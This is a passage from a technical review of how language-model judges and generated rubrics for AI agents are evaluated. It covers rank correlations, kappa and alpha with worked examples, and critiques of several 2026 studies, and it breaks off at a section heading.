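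The raters first saw the task, the attempt and the generated rubric's criteria, but no scores. After recording their own judgements, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The researchers merged the outcome labels by majority vote, with a third person breaking ties.

| Outcome labels | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the verifier and the merged labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |
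| Kappa between raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Share of attempts on which two raters agreed | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Share of attempts passed by people that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |

Raters changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's verdict. Of these, 33 moved towards the verdict, including 31 that changed from success to failure.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier helped people notice failures they had missed. One rater described a task to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the rater passed it, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same search results. The rater could check this against the screenshots, and changing the label made it more accurate.

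The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to move towards an answer one has already seen. The raters had to say whether they agreed with a specific verdict, and almost every change was towards that verdict. They didn't accept every verdict, because the verifier still rejected 35% of the attempts they passed, and they agreed with one another only slightly more often than before. But some may have deferred to it on borderline cases. The study can't separate the two effects, since every rater who took a second look also saw the verdict. Asking some raters to look again without the verdict, or showing them a deliberately wrong one, would help show how much of the change was anchoring.

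This affects the study's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. The claim rests on a kappa for outcomes of 0.58 between the verifier and the raters, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between raters. According to a note in the appendix, the 0.58 uses labels from after the raters had seen the verifier's verdict. It is also an average over three runs of the verifier, which probably explains why it differs from the 0.63 in the table. With the independent labels, the verifier's agreement with people was 0.39, much lower than the 0.57 between raters. The gap may be understated, because the 0.39 measures agreement with merged labels, which are usually easier to match than individual ones.

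The claim is better supported for process scores. The scores that raters gave before seeing the verdict correlated with the verifier's at 0.61, almost the same as the 0.62 between raters. But the raters and the verifier both used the verifier's rubric, so, as with iOSWorld, their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

The later labels may still be the better record of which attempts succeeded, especially where the verifier pointed to a mistake that anyone can confirm. They are less suitable for evaluating the verifier or comparing it with other judges whose verdicts the raters never saw. A developer can keep both sets, using the earlier labels to measure agreement and the later ones to look for human mistakes.

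## Computing a rank correlation and reading it correctly

Once people have ranked some attempts and a judge has scored them, several statistics can measure how well the scores match the ranking. Some compare only the order, while others also compare the scores themselves, so a judge can look good on one statistic and poor on another. Its result can also change with the choice of attempts.

### Six attempts, ranked twice

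Suppose people rank six attempts from A, the best, to F, the worst. A judge with a generated rubric scores the same attempts:

| Attempt | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 4 | 3.0 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| F | 6 | 2.2 | 6 | 0 |

C and E have the same score, so each gets a rank of 2.5, the average of second and third place. People and the judge disagree most about E, which people ranked second to last and the judge ranked near the top.

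Spearman's rho turns the differences in rank into one number. For n attempts, the formula is:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 11.5, so rho is 1 − 69 ÷ 210, or 0.67. This formula is exact only when there are no ties. Software usually calculates rho as Pearson's r between the two columns of ranks, which also gives 0.67 here.

Pearson's r measures how close the points on a graph of two sets of numbers, x and y, come to a straight line:

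r = sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) ÷ √(sum of (x − mean of x)² × sum of (y − mean of y)²)

Researchers usually compute Pearson's r from the scores themselves, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. If F had scored 1.0 instead of 2.2, rho would stay at 0.67, but r would change.

Kendall's tau-b looks at pairs of attempts instead. Six attempts make 15 pairs. The judge puts 11 of them in the same order as people do and three in the opposite order (B and C, B and E, D and E), and it ties C with E. The formula subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and adjusts for ties:

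tau-b = (right − wrong) ÷ √(pairs people didn't tie × pairs the judge didn't tie)

This gives 8 ÷ √(15 × 14), or 0.55.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders correctly. It is 11 of 14, or 79%, if the tie is left out, and 11 of 15, or 73%, if the tie counts as a mistake. A tau-b of 0.55, a rho of 0.67 and a pairwise accuracy of 79% all describe the same two rankings, so readers need to know which measure each study used before comparing results. A judge that flipped a coin would average 50% on pairwise accuracy but 0 on tau-b and rho.

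With so few attempts, a single one can change rho a lot. Without E, the judge's only mistake is to swap B and C, and rho rises to 0.90.

### Order and absolute scores

If the judge had scored every attempt one point lower, none of these four measures would change. Cohen's kappa could, because it compares labels or scores directly:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

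Suppose people pass A, B and C, and the judge passes any attempt it scores 4 or higher, which means A, B, C and E. They agree on five of the six labels, or 0.83. People pass half of the attempts and the judge passes two-thirds, so they would agree on half of the labels by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.67. If every score drops by one point, the judge passes nothing and kappa falls to 0, although the order of the attempts stays the same.

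For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The usual version squares the differences, so being two points off counts four times as much as being one point off:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form. It estimates chance from all the raters' scores together, and it can handle more than two raters.

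| Measure | Can it change if the judge scores everything one point lower? | Can it change if the judge keeps the order but stretches some gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r on scores | No | Yes |
| Spearman's rho | No | No |
| Kendall's tau-b | No | No |
| Pairwise accuracy | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa, plain or weighted | Yes | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha on scores | Yes | Yes |

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), nine language models played the controller in a transcript of a real flight over the San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 judged the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and a human expert marked 180 of them on the same criteria. Rho between the judge and the expert was similar for phraseology (0.45) and conciseness (0.41), but weighted kappa was 0.36 for phraseology and 0.59 for conciseness. The expert's average mark was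 1.06 points higher than the judge's for phraseology, but only 0.17 higher for conciseness.

The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. Someone choosing the better of two agents needs scores that rank them correctly. Awadallah and colleagues also need the scores to be at the right level, because they use a fixed process score threshold of 0.8 to admit attempts to their training data.

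### What the 0.79 compares

The best-known figure for Ding's system is an r of 0.79 with human experts on WebArena. The three experts who labelled the 300 randomly chosen pairs of attempts for each benchmark were language researchers with at least two years' experience in evaluating models. GPT-4o was the judge. The study also covered ToolBench, where agents call online services, and AgentBench, where they work with code, operating systems and databases:

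| Method | WebArena | ToolBench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| G-Eval | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Judge without a rubric | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Generated rubric, no filter | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Generated rubric, with filter | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The judge without a rubric makes one call per attempt, while the rubric system makes about 40. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra computation.

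Ding's r of 0.79 is probably a correlation between scores, although Ding describes it as one between the judge's rankings and the experts' rankings. Ding also looks for cases where the human and judge scores differ by more than one point, which suggests that the experts gave scores as well as rankings. If the calculation used ranks, r would be rho. A correlation between scores doesn't directly measure how often the judge picks the better attempt. But if both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, an r of 0.79 corresponds to ordering about 79% of random pairs correctly, and an r of 0.64 to about 72%.

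Correlations with different kinds of human or reference data are also hard to compare. Bell-shaped scores, for example, can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no label. Even if the scores separated every pass from every failure, r would be at most about 0.80. This limit applies to Ding's result on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where the scores had an r of 0.77 with the pass-or-fail results of automatic tests. Ding calls this only 0.02 below the WebArena result.

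### Which pairs the 0.79 covers

The 0.79 also depends on the filter that rejects any attempt with a low score on a single criterion. Ding compared several filters on WebArena:

| Filter | Pairs kept | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.71 |
| Keep the top 80% | 80.0% | 0.73 |
| Total score of at least 3.5 | 72.3% | 0.74 |
| Minimum score on every criterion | 61.5% | 0.79 |
| All filters together | 47.2% | 0.78 |

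Ding doesn't state which pairs went into each correlation, but the method makes it fairly clear. The filter keeps or discards attempts without changing their total scores, so it can change r only by changing which pairs are included. The r of 0.71 must cover all 300 pairs, while the 0.79 almost certainly covers only the 61.5% that passed the filter, or about 185 pairs.

The filter raises r for the same reason that dropping E raised rho in the example. It removes attempts with a serious weakness, which good marks elsewhere can hide in the total. People are especially likely to disagree with those attempts' totals. Filtering is reasonable for choosing training examples, because a developer can discard doubtful pairs, but it's less useful for ranking agents, because every attempt needs a score.

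The comparison with the judge without a rubric is also uneven. That judge has no criterion scores to filter, so its 0.64 presumably covers all the pairs. When the generated rubric is also scored on all the pairs, its advantage falls from 0.15 to 0.07.

The 0.07 advantage over the judge without a rubric is uncertain too, because Ding gives three values for the unfiltered system on WebArena: 0.71 in the comparison of filters, 0.74 in the main results and 0.75 in a test that removes one component at a time. The two higher values would make the advantage 0.10 or 0.11. A generated rubric probably helps, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

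In the test of components, generic fixed criteria reached 0.51, lower than the 0.64 of the judge with no rubric. According to the table's caption, the filter was on for that test, so the two figures may cover different pairs. But the result suggests that a badly chosen rubric can be worse than none.

### A rho of 0.98 from five groups

Ding also sorted the attempts into five groups by the judge's score. On average, attempts that scored 1 were at the 12th percentile of the human ranking, those that scored 3 were at the 51st, and those that scored 5 were at the 91st. Ding reports a rho of 0.98 for this relationship, with p < 0.001.

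Five groups can't produce that value of rho. For five items without ties, rho is 1 minus the sum of squared rank differences divided by 20. That sum is always even, so rho can only be a multiple of 0.1. If the average percentile rises from each group to the next, rho is exactly 1. The p-value is also too small for five groups. They have 120 possible orders, so a random order would match perfectly with a probability of 1/120, or about 0.008.

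The 0.98 may be Pearson's r between the five scores and the five averages. However it was calculated, it is a poor guide to single attempts, because averaging hides the judge's mistakes, which are the attempts that people ranked much higher or lower than the rest of the group. The r of 0.79 in the chart's caption, the same as for WebArena as a whole, is more useful for deciding whether to trust the score of one attempt.

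### Agreement between repeated runs

For reliability, Ding ran each judge three times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs:

| Method | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Generated rubric, no filter | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generated rubric, with filter | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Generated rubrics made the scores more repeatable, although the version without a filter fell just short of Ding's own standard of 0.80 on ToolBench. Reliability varied by criterion, with an alpha of 0.91 for whether the agent used its tools accurately and 0.79 for correctness, which requires a broader judgement.

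The judge model also matters. Ding's system had an alpha of 0.82 and an r of 0.75 with Llama-3.1-70B in place of GPT-4o, and an alpha of 0.77 and an r of 0.68 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

These alphas probably leave out the variation that comes from writing a new rubric for each run, because the system reuses saved rubrics and the three runs likely shared them.

### Single replies and whole models

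A correlation over the average scores of models is often much higher than one over single pieces of work. In the air traffic study, Ghazanfari and colleagues calculated both. The table shows rho with the expert's overall marks for the judge and for two automatic measures. One of these is ROUGE-L, which here counts the words a reply shares with the real controller's, and the other compares the meaning of the two replies with a small language model:

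| Measure | 180 single replies | Averages of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Averaging cancels out many of the errors on individual replies. If a measure scores one reply too high and another from the same model too low, the model's average can still be right. ROUGE-L is a poor guide to whether an individual reply is good, yet it ranks the models almost as well as the judge does. A high system-level correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge scores individual replies accurately. It can justify using the judge to compare models, but not to decide which replies to keep for training.

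Nine models are also very few. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval around the judge's correlation of 0.86 at about 0.46 to 0.97, so the study doesn't establish whether the judge is really better than ROUGE-L at ranking models.

The way Ghazanfari and colleagues chose the replies makes the 0.86 harder to interpret. For each model, they took ten replies with high scores from the judge, five with middling scores and five with low scores. In the full set, the judge's average overall score for each model ranged from 1.45 to 3.13. The sample gave every model a similar mix of scores, which removed most of these differences before the comparison with the expert. A random sample from each model would have tested the ranking better.

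The expert also saw the judge's scores while marking, so anchoring on them could have raised all of the judge's correlations. The same may have happened with Rosset and colleagues' verifier.

### When most scores are similar

The same 180 replies show how a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. Rho was 0.67 over all of them, but only 0.44 among the replies the judge had scored low, 0.36 among the middling ones and 0.20 among the high ones. The judge was the same throughout, but replies of similar quality are harder to rank because small errors are enough to change their order. A judge will therefore often have a lower correlation on a set of strong agents than on a mix of strong and weak ones. Correlations from two studies are comparable only if the quality of the work varied by a similar amount in both.

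Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, use a narrow range to explain a weak result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a model's advice on business decisions. Sixteen practising managers marked ten of the answers on the same four criteria, from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Rho | Judge's average | Managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
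| Quality of the justification | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Keeping to the constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Whether a manager could act on it | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

They attribute the 0.530 to scores near the top of the scale, which leave little variation to rank. But the managers' averages were near the top for all four criteria, and the highest was for keeping to the constraints, where rho was 0.898. Only the judge's average was unusually high for the criterion with the 0.530, so a narrow range in the judge's scores may explain the lower correlation. The averages can't confirm this because they don't show how spread out the scores were.

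The difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance. With ten answers, the 95% interval around 0.530 runs from about −0.15 to 0.87, and the interval around 0.915 runs from about 0.67 to 0.98. The intervals overlap, so the judge may be equally good on both criteria.

Over all 40 pairs of marks, rho was 0.715, tau 0.606 and r 0.729. The overall rho is lower than rho for two of the individual criteria. The judge was harshest about the constraints, where the managers were most generous, so combining the criteria counts that difference as a ranking error. In other data, combining groups can raise a correlation. If both people and a judge score easy tasks higher than hard ones, they will seem to agree even if they rank the attempts at each task differently.

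The judge's marks also averaged about one point lower than the managers', 3.53 against 4.58, and only 57.5% were within one point of the managers' average. Ozturk Birim and colleagues prefer rank correlations for testing a judge because other agreement measures assume that all raters use the scale in the same way. That is a good reason if the judge only has to compare answers, which is mostly how they used it. A rank correlation wouldn't support a claim about how good the advice is, since the judge's marks suggest it is mediocre and the managers' marks suggest it is very good.

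### Ties and small numbers of agents

Ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores. With 40 scores from 1 to 5, at least 140 of the 780 pairs must be ties, even if the judge uses every score equally often. If people's average marks have no ties, tau-b can't exceed about 0.91. Anyone reporting pairwise accuracy also has to say whether they drop ties or count them as mistakes.

Gupta and Chandwani (2026) measured the effect of a finer scale in *LH-Bench*. Three coding agents made educational videos and presentations, and a judge scored each chapter. Changing the scale from three points to five reduced ties by 49%. Agreement with experts on which of two chapters was better rose from 46.5% to 52.0% over 275 comparisons. The three-point scale had therefore caused part of the disagreement because it was too coarse to show small differences, but the judge still disagreed with the experts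 almost half the time on the five-point scale.

For another set of tasks, the same three agents turned website designs from the program Figma into working code. Three judges scored how well each agent worked, and a fourth compared screenshots of the result with the original design. A human expert also made 135 choices between two finished websites without knowing which agent had built them or how the judges had scored them. Gupta and Chandwani converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

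| Agent | Judges' score for the process | Judge's score for the website | Human Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.27 ± 0.14 | 4.19 ± 0.28 | 1039 (987 to 1093) |
| Codex | 3.16 ± 0.15 | 3.94 ± 0.36 | 1054 (1005 to 1114) |
| Gemini CLI | 2.80 ± 0.11 | 3.73 ± 0.44 | 907 (842 to 965) |

The judges put Claude Code ahead of Codex on both scores. The expert's choices favoured Codex by 15 Elo points, which means winning only about 52% of the time, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Both agents beat Gemini CLI more clearly (p = 0.036 and 0.047). The judges and the expert agree on which agent is worst, but the expert's choices don't support the judges' order for the other two.

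The judges' own scores don't support it firmly either. The 95% intervals, shown as ± figures, overlap for Claude Code and Codex on both scores, and one of the three process judges put Codex ahead, 3.51 to 3.50. The intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the original set contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

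With only three agents, a match between two rankings isn't very informative. There are six possible orders, so a judge that ranked the agents at random would get the order right one time in six. Rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. For individual websites, Gupta and Chandwani found almost no agreement between the expert and the judges, with a kappa of 0.08 for the result and 0.06 for the process. As in the air traffic study, agreement was much higher for averages than for individual pieces of work.

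A bootstrap also measures only the variation in the data it resamples. All 135 choices came from one expert, so resampling them cannot show whether a second expert would have preferred the same websites.

### Which judges rank agents correctly

Many judges of agents give only a pass or a fail, and developers usually report how often those verdicts are right. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such figures predict a correct ranking. Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones, each labelled as a success or failure by two to four people. They combined six ways of judging with five language models to make 30 judges.

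Each judge was scored on five standard measures. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes. F1 combines precision and recall, and balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on real successes and its accuracy on real failures.

They then ranked the agents by success rate, once with the human labels and once with the judge's verdicts, and used rho to compare the two rankings. Finally, they checked which measures were highest for the judges that ranked the agents best:

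| Measure of the judge | Rho with correct ranking of agents (95% interval) | Rho with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 (0.66 to 0.92) | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 (0.66 to 0.92) | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.91) | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 (0.43 to 0.85) | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 (−0.23 to 0.30) | −0.22 |

A judge's precision had no relationship with whether it ranked agents correctly. Suppose one agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts and another in five of ten. A strict judge passes three of the first agent's successes, four of the second agent's, and none of the failures. Its precision is perfect, but it ranks the worse agent higher because it missed more of the better agent's successes. F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy all fall when a judge misses successes, so they are more likely to reveal this problem.

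The most accurate judge was a simple prompt that showed Gemini 3 Flash the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. It judged 90.9% of the attempts correctly, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Another method had a model break each task into necessary steps and check them one by one, which is close to using a generated rubric. This method was less accurate than the simple prompt with each of the five models. Its accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 83.7%, compared with 84.9% to 90.9% for the simple prompt.

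The intervals in the table come from a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts. Up to four agents attempted each task, and their results aren't independent, because an unclear task can lead the judge to misgrade every attempt at it. Resampling single attempts would treat them as independent and would usually make the intervals too narrow.

The 24 agents in Wang and colleagues' study were easier to rank correctly than they might seem. They are four models, each tested on six benchmarks. GPT-5-mini had the highest success rate on every benchmark, and some benchmarks were much harder than others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, succeeded in 53.7% of its attempts on one benchmark and 13.7% on another. A judge can get a high correlation partly by detecting these large differences, but choosing between two similar agents on one benchmark requires detecting small ones. Wang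 and colleagues also point out that they measured the judges' quality and the judges' rankings on the same 931 attempts, so the relationship between the two might be weaker on new attempts.

Precision may still matter when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, because every false pass rewards a failure. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent twice, each time with a different judge. Both judges were right 88.8% of the time. The agent reached a success rate of 42.6% with the judge whose precision was 93.7%, and 39.9% with the one whose precision was 80.2%. These figures come from the best point in each training run. At the end of training, the two agents were level on the full set of tasks, so the advantage of higher precision is uncertain.

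## Telling a bad rubric from a judge that misapplies a good one

A low rank correlation shows that a judge and people disagree, but not why. Suppose one agent reports a hotel room for the wrong dates, another correctly finds that the hotel is full, and the judge prefers the first. The rubric may have no criterion about dates, which would be a rubric error, or it may have one and the judge may have overlooked the dates on the page, which would be a judge error. Each error needs its own fix, so to find out whether the rubric or the judge is at fault, researchers change one and leave the other alone.

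### Changing only the rubric

The most direct test has the same judge compare the same work twice, once with a generated rubric and once with one written by people. The model, prompt and settings stay the same, so any improvement must come from the rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences.

The response pairs come from existing datasets of chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, filtered to those that are hard in at least one of three ways. In some, the instruction makes several demands, including unstated ones. In others, the response that people rejected looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. In still others, a judge has to check the reasoning because a correct final answer can hide faulty steps.

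For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only what both supported, and the team then checked for contradictions and overlap. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often they chose the response that people preferred:

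| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

A coin flip would score 50%. Writing its own rubric raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score by 19 points, but the other six judges gained only 2 to 7 points from writing theirs. Switching from their own rubric to the human one raised all seven judges' scores by 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge with a human rubric, scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

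These figures don't show how often generated rubrics fail on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a judge, which is why two of the models did worse than chance without a rubric. On easier pairs, a judge can often pick the better response with a mediocre rubric or none at all, so the gap would probably be smaller. The human rubrics also had two authors, a reviewer and several checks, while each model used its own unreviewed rubric. A person working alone might have done less well than this team.

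Zhang and colleagues also changed the judge. Two people and Gemini each judged the same 100 pairs with both kinds of rubric:

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric made a difference of 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini. Changing the judge made a difference of only 9 points with the human rubric and 7 with Gemini's, and with 100 pairs, differences that small could partly be chance. Most of Gemini's errors with its own rubric therefore came from the rubric. People who followed that rubric made most of them too, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well people would have done with no rubric.

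### What the generated rubrics left out

To see how the rubrics differed, Zhang and colleagues had a language model match generated criteria to human ones. Two criteria matched only if they checked the same requirement and would accept and reject essentially the same responses. "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?" On a sample of 200 generated criteria, the model agreed with human annotators 79% of the time. The table covers five published methods for generating rubrics:

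| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria missing | Generated criteria without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 64.6% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 59.6% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 46.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 52.5% | 72.6% |

Every method missed nearly half or more of the human criteria. CheckEval missed the fewest, perhaps because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. The models were good at listing what an instruction states, but often left out what it only implies, such as the need to refuse an unsafe request or admit that a task is impossible.

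Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but a criterion without a match isn't necessarily wrong. It may be broader or narrower than a human one, or a sensible requirement that the annotators left out to keep their rubric short. Length alone also produces unmatched criteria. If a rubric with 15 criteria covered all five in a human rubric once each, the other ten would have no match, a rate of 67%, which isn't much lower than OpenRubric's 72.6%.

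Another of their measurements suggests that most generated criteria are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 for irrelevant or invented to 5 for essential. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Criteria that were strict but unnecessary, such as requiring a software library the user never mentioned, made up 13.7% of the generated ones and 8.4% of the human ones. Such criteria can cause a good response to fail. But a model gave the ratings, and it may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the rubrics.

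Generating more rubrics for the same instruction didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. Extra samples can't add a criterion the model always omits, though they can even out random differences between drafts.

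Adding human criteria did improve Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, from 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric to 85.3% with up to eight. Two human criteria gave more accurate judgments than a whole generated rubric, so the longer generated rubrics weren't failing for lack of criteria.

### Comparisons that change more than the rubric

Gupta and Chandwani also compared model-written and expert-written rubrics on the same work. Three judges from different companies scored 92 attempts to turn website designs into code. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with four written by front-end engineers. The engineers tied their rubrics to events that a judge can find in the record, such as whether the agent saved the design's colours and fonts to a file before it built any components.

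Gupta and Chandwani credit the improvement to the experts who wrote the new rubrics, but there were also fewer of them, and four broad rubrics may be easier to apply consistently than eight narrow ones. The new rubrics mainly brought Gemini's judgments closer to those of Claude and GPT-5.2. Kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.65 between Gemini and Claude and from 0.31 to 0.52 between Gemini and GPT-5.2, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 between Claude and GPT-5.2.

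These figures also measure agreement among models. On individual websites, the judges still had almost no agreement with the human expert, so the expert rubrics made the scores more reliable without making them noticeably valid.

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models write criteria for four kinds of text, then tested how consistently other models could apply them. Between 59% and 94% of the criteria matched a human-written one, depending on the model and prompt. This is much higher than in RubricBench, but the task was easier. The models wrote one rubric for a whole dataset, mostly of broad qualities such as relevance and coherence, and a generated criterion counted as a match if it covered most of a human one's description.

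The next table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the judges, from the criterion with the lowest agreement to the one with the highest:

| Who wrote the rubric | Replies in conversations | Summaries of biomedical papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| People | 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

On the biomedical summaries, the judges barely agreed with each other, whether the rubric was human-written or generated. Even with the human criteria, the rho between their scores and human scores was −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on the conversations. Replacing the generated criteria with human ones would therefore do little. The problem is more likely that the judges can't assess the science, although the summaries may instead have been too similar in quality to tell apart. Siro and colleagues didn't compare scores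 from the generated criteria with human scores, so their study can't show which kind of rubric is more valid.

### Why a good-looking rubric can rank badly

Experts who read generated rubrics often think well of them. In Ding's study, where five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks, the generated rubrics scored 4.3 out of 5 for relevance and 4.2 for avoiding overlap, while rubrics by human experts scored 4.6 and 4.4. Ding describes the gap as negligible and 0.3 on every measure, but it was 0.2 for overlap and 0.4 for completeness. The model sometimes missed criteria that the human experts had included for unusual situations, such as a website that limits how many requests an agent can make.

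RubricBench covers chat responses and difficult pairs, so it doesn't directly contradict these ratings. But even on the same tasks, a rubric could get high marks from readers and still rank the work badly. Suppose both Legoland agents open the right website, find the hotel, avoid needless clicks and write a clear message, but only one searches for the right dates. A rubric with criteria for the first four covers most of what matters, and a reader might give it a 4 for completeness. It still gives both agents the same score because it has no criterion for the dates.

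Readers can also judge the criteria listed in a rubric more easily than they can notice a missing one. To notice a gap, they have to imagine how an attempt could go wrong without help from the rubric.

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, measured how well scores from generated rubrics match scores from expert ones. The experiment used 300 health questions from HealthBench, each with a rubric and a response by physicians. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote new rubrics in six ways. An even smaller one then scored each physician's response twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The table shows rho between the two sets of scores, along with how closely the rubrics resembled the physicians' in wording (by ROUGE-L) and in meaning (by a language model's ratings), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

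| How the model wrote the rubric | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Rho between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions only | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| With random example rubrics | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| After training to imitate physicians' rubrics | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| With rubrics for similar questions, after reasoning | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
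| With rubrics for similar questions, without reasoning | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model partly for writing rubrics that resembled the physicians'. The resulting rubrics were closer to the physicians' in wording and meaning than rubrics written from instructions alone, but their scores agreed least with the scores from the physicians' rubrics. Similarity to an expert rubric is therefore not enough to show that the scores will agree, and the scores still need to be tested.

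The best method, which Dhole calls RubricRAG, provides the model with physicians' rubrics for similar questions, but its rho of 0.55 is still moderate. Each question had only one response, so rho compares scores across questions and doesn't test whether a rubric can rank several answers to the same question. Larger models might do better.

Dhole's results also show that the number of unmatched criteria depends heavily on the similarity threshold for a match. When the model worked from instructions only, 56% of its criteria had no match at a threshold of 0.2, but only 9% had none at 0.1. At the 0.2 threshold, showing the model rubrics for similar questions reduced the share of its criteria without a match to 42% and the share of physician criteria it missed from 56% to 41%. It also led to more repetition, which can give one requirement too much weight.

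One of the rubrics that Dhole prints has a more basic fault. The question comes from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Working from instructions only, the model wrote ten criteria that all describe good behaviour, but it gave positive points to five and negative points to the other five. Recommending immediate transfer to a better-equipped facility carries 5 points, for example, while "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" carries −5.

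The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17. If the judge applies the rubric literally, a response that does everything right scores 0. If it also suggested managing complications at home, it would no longer lose those 5 points and would score 5. Someone reading only the criteria could easily approve this rubric, although it rewards dangerous advice. The same mistake may be common, since rubrics written this way gave the physicians' responses an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

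### Errors that remain with a human rubric

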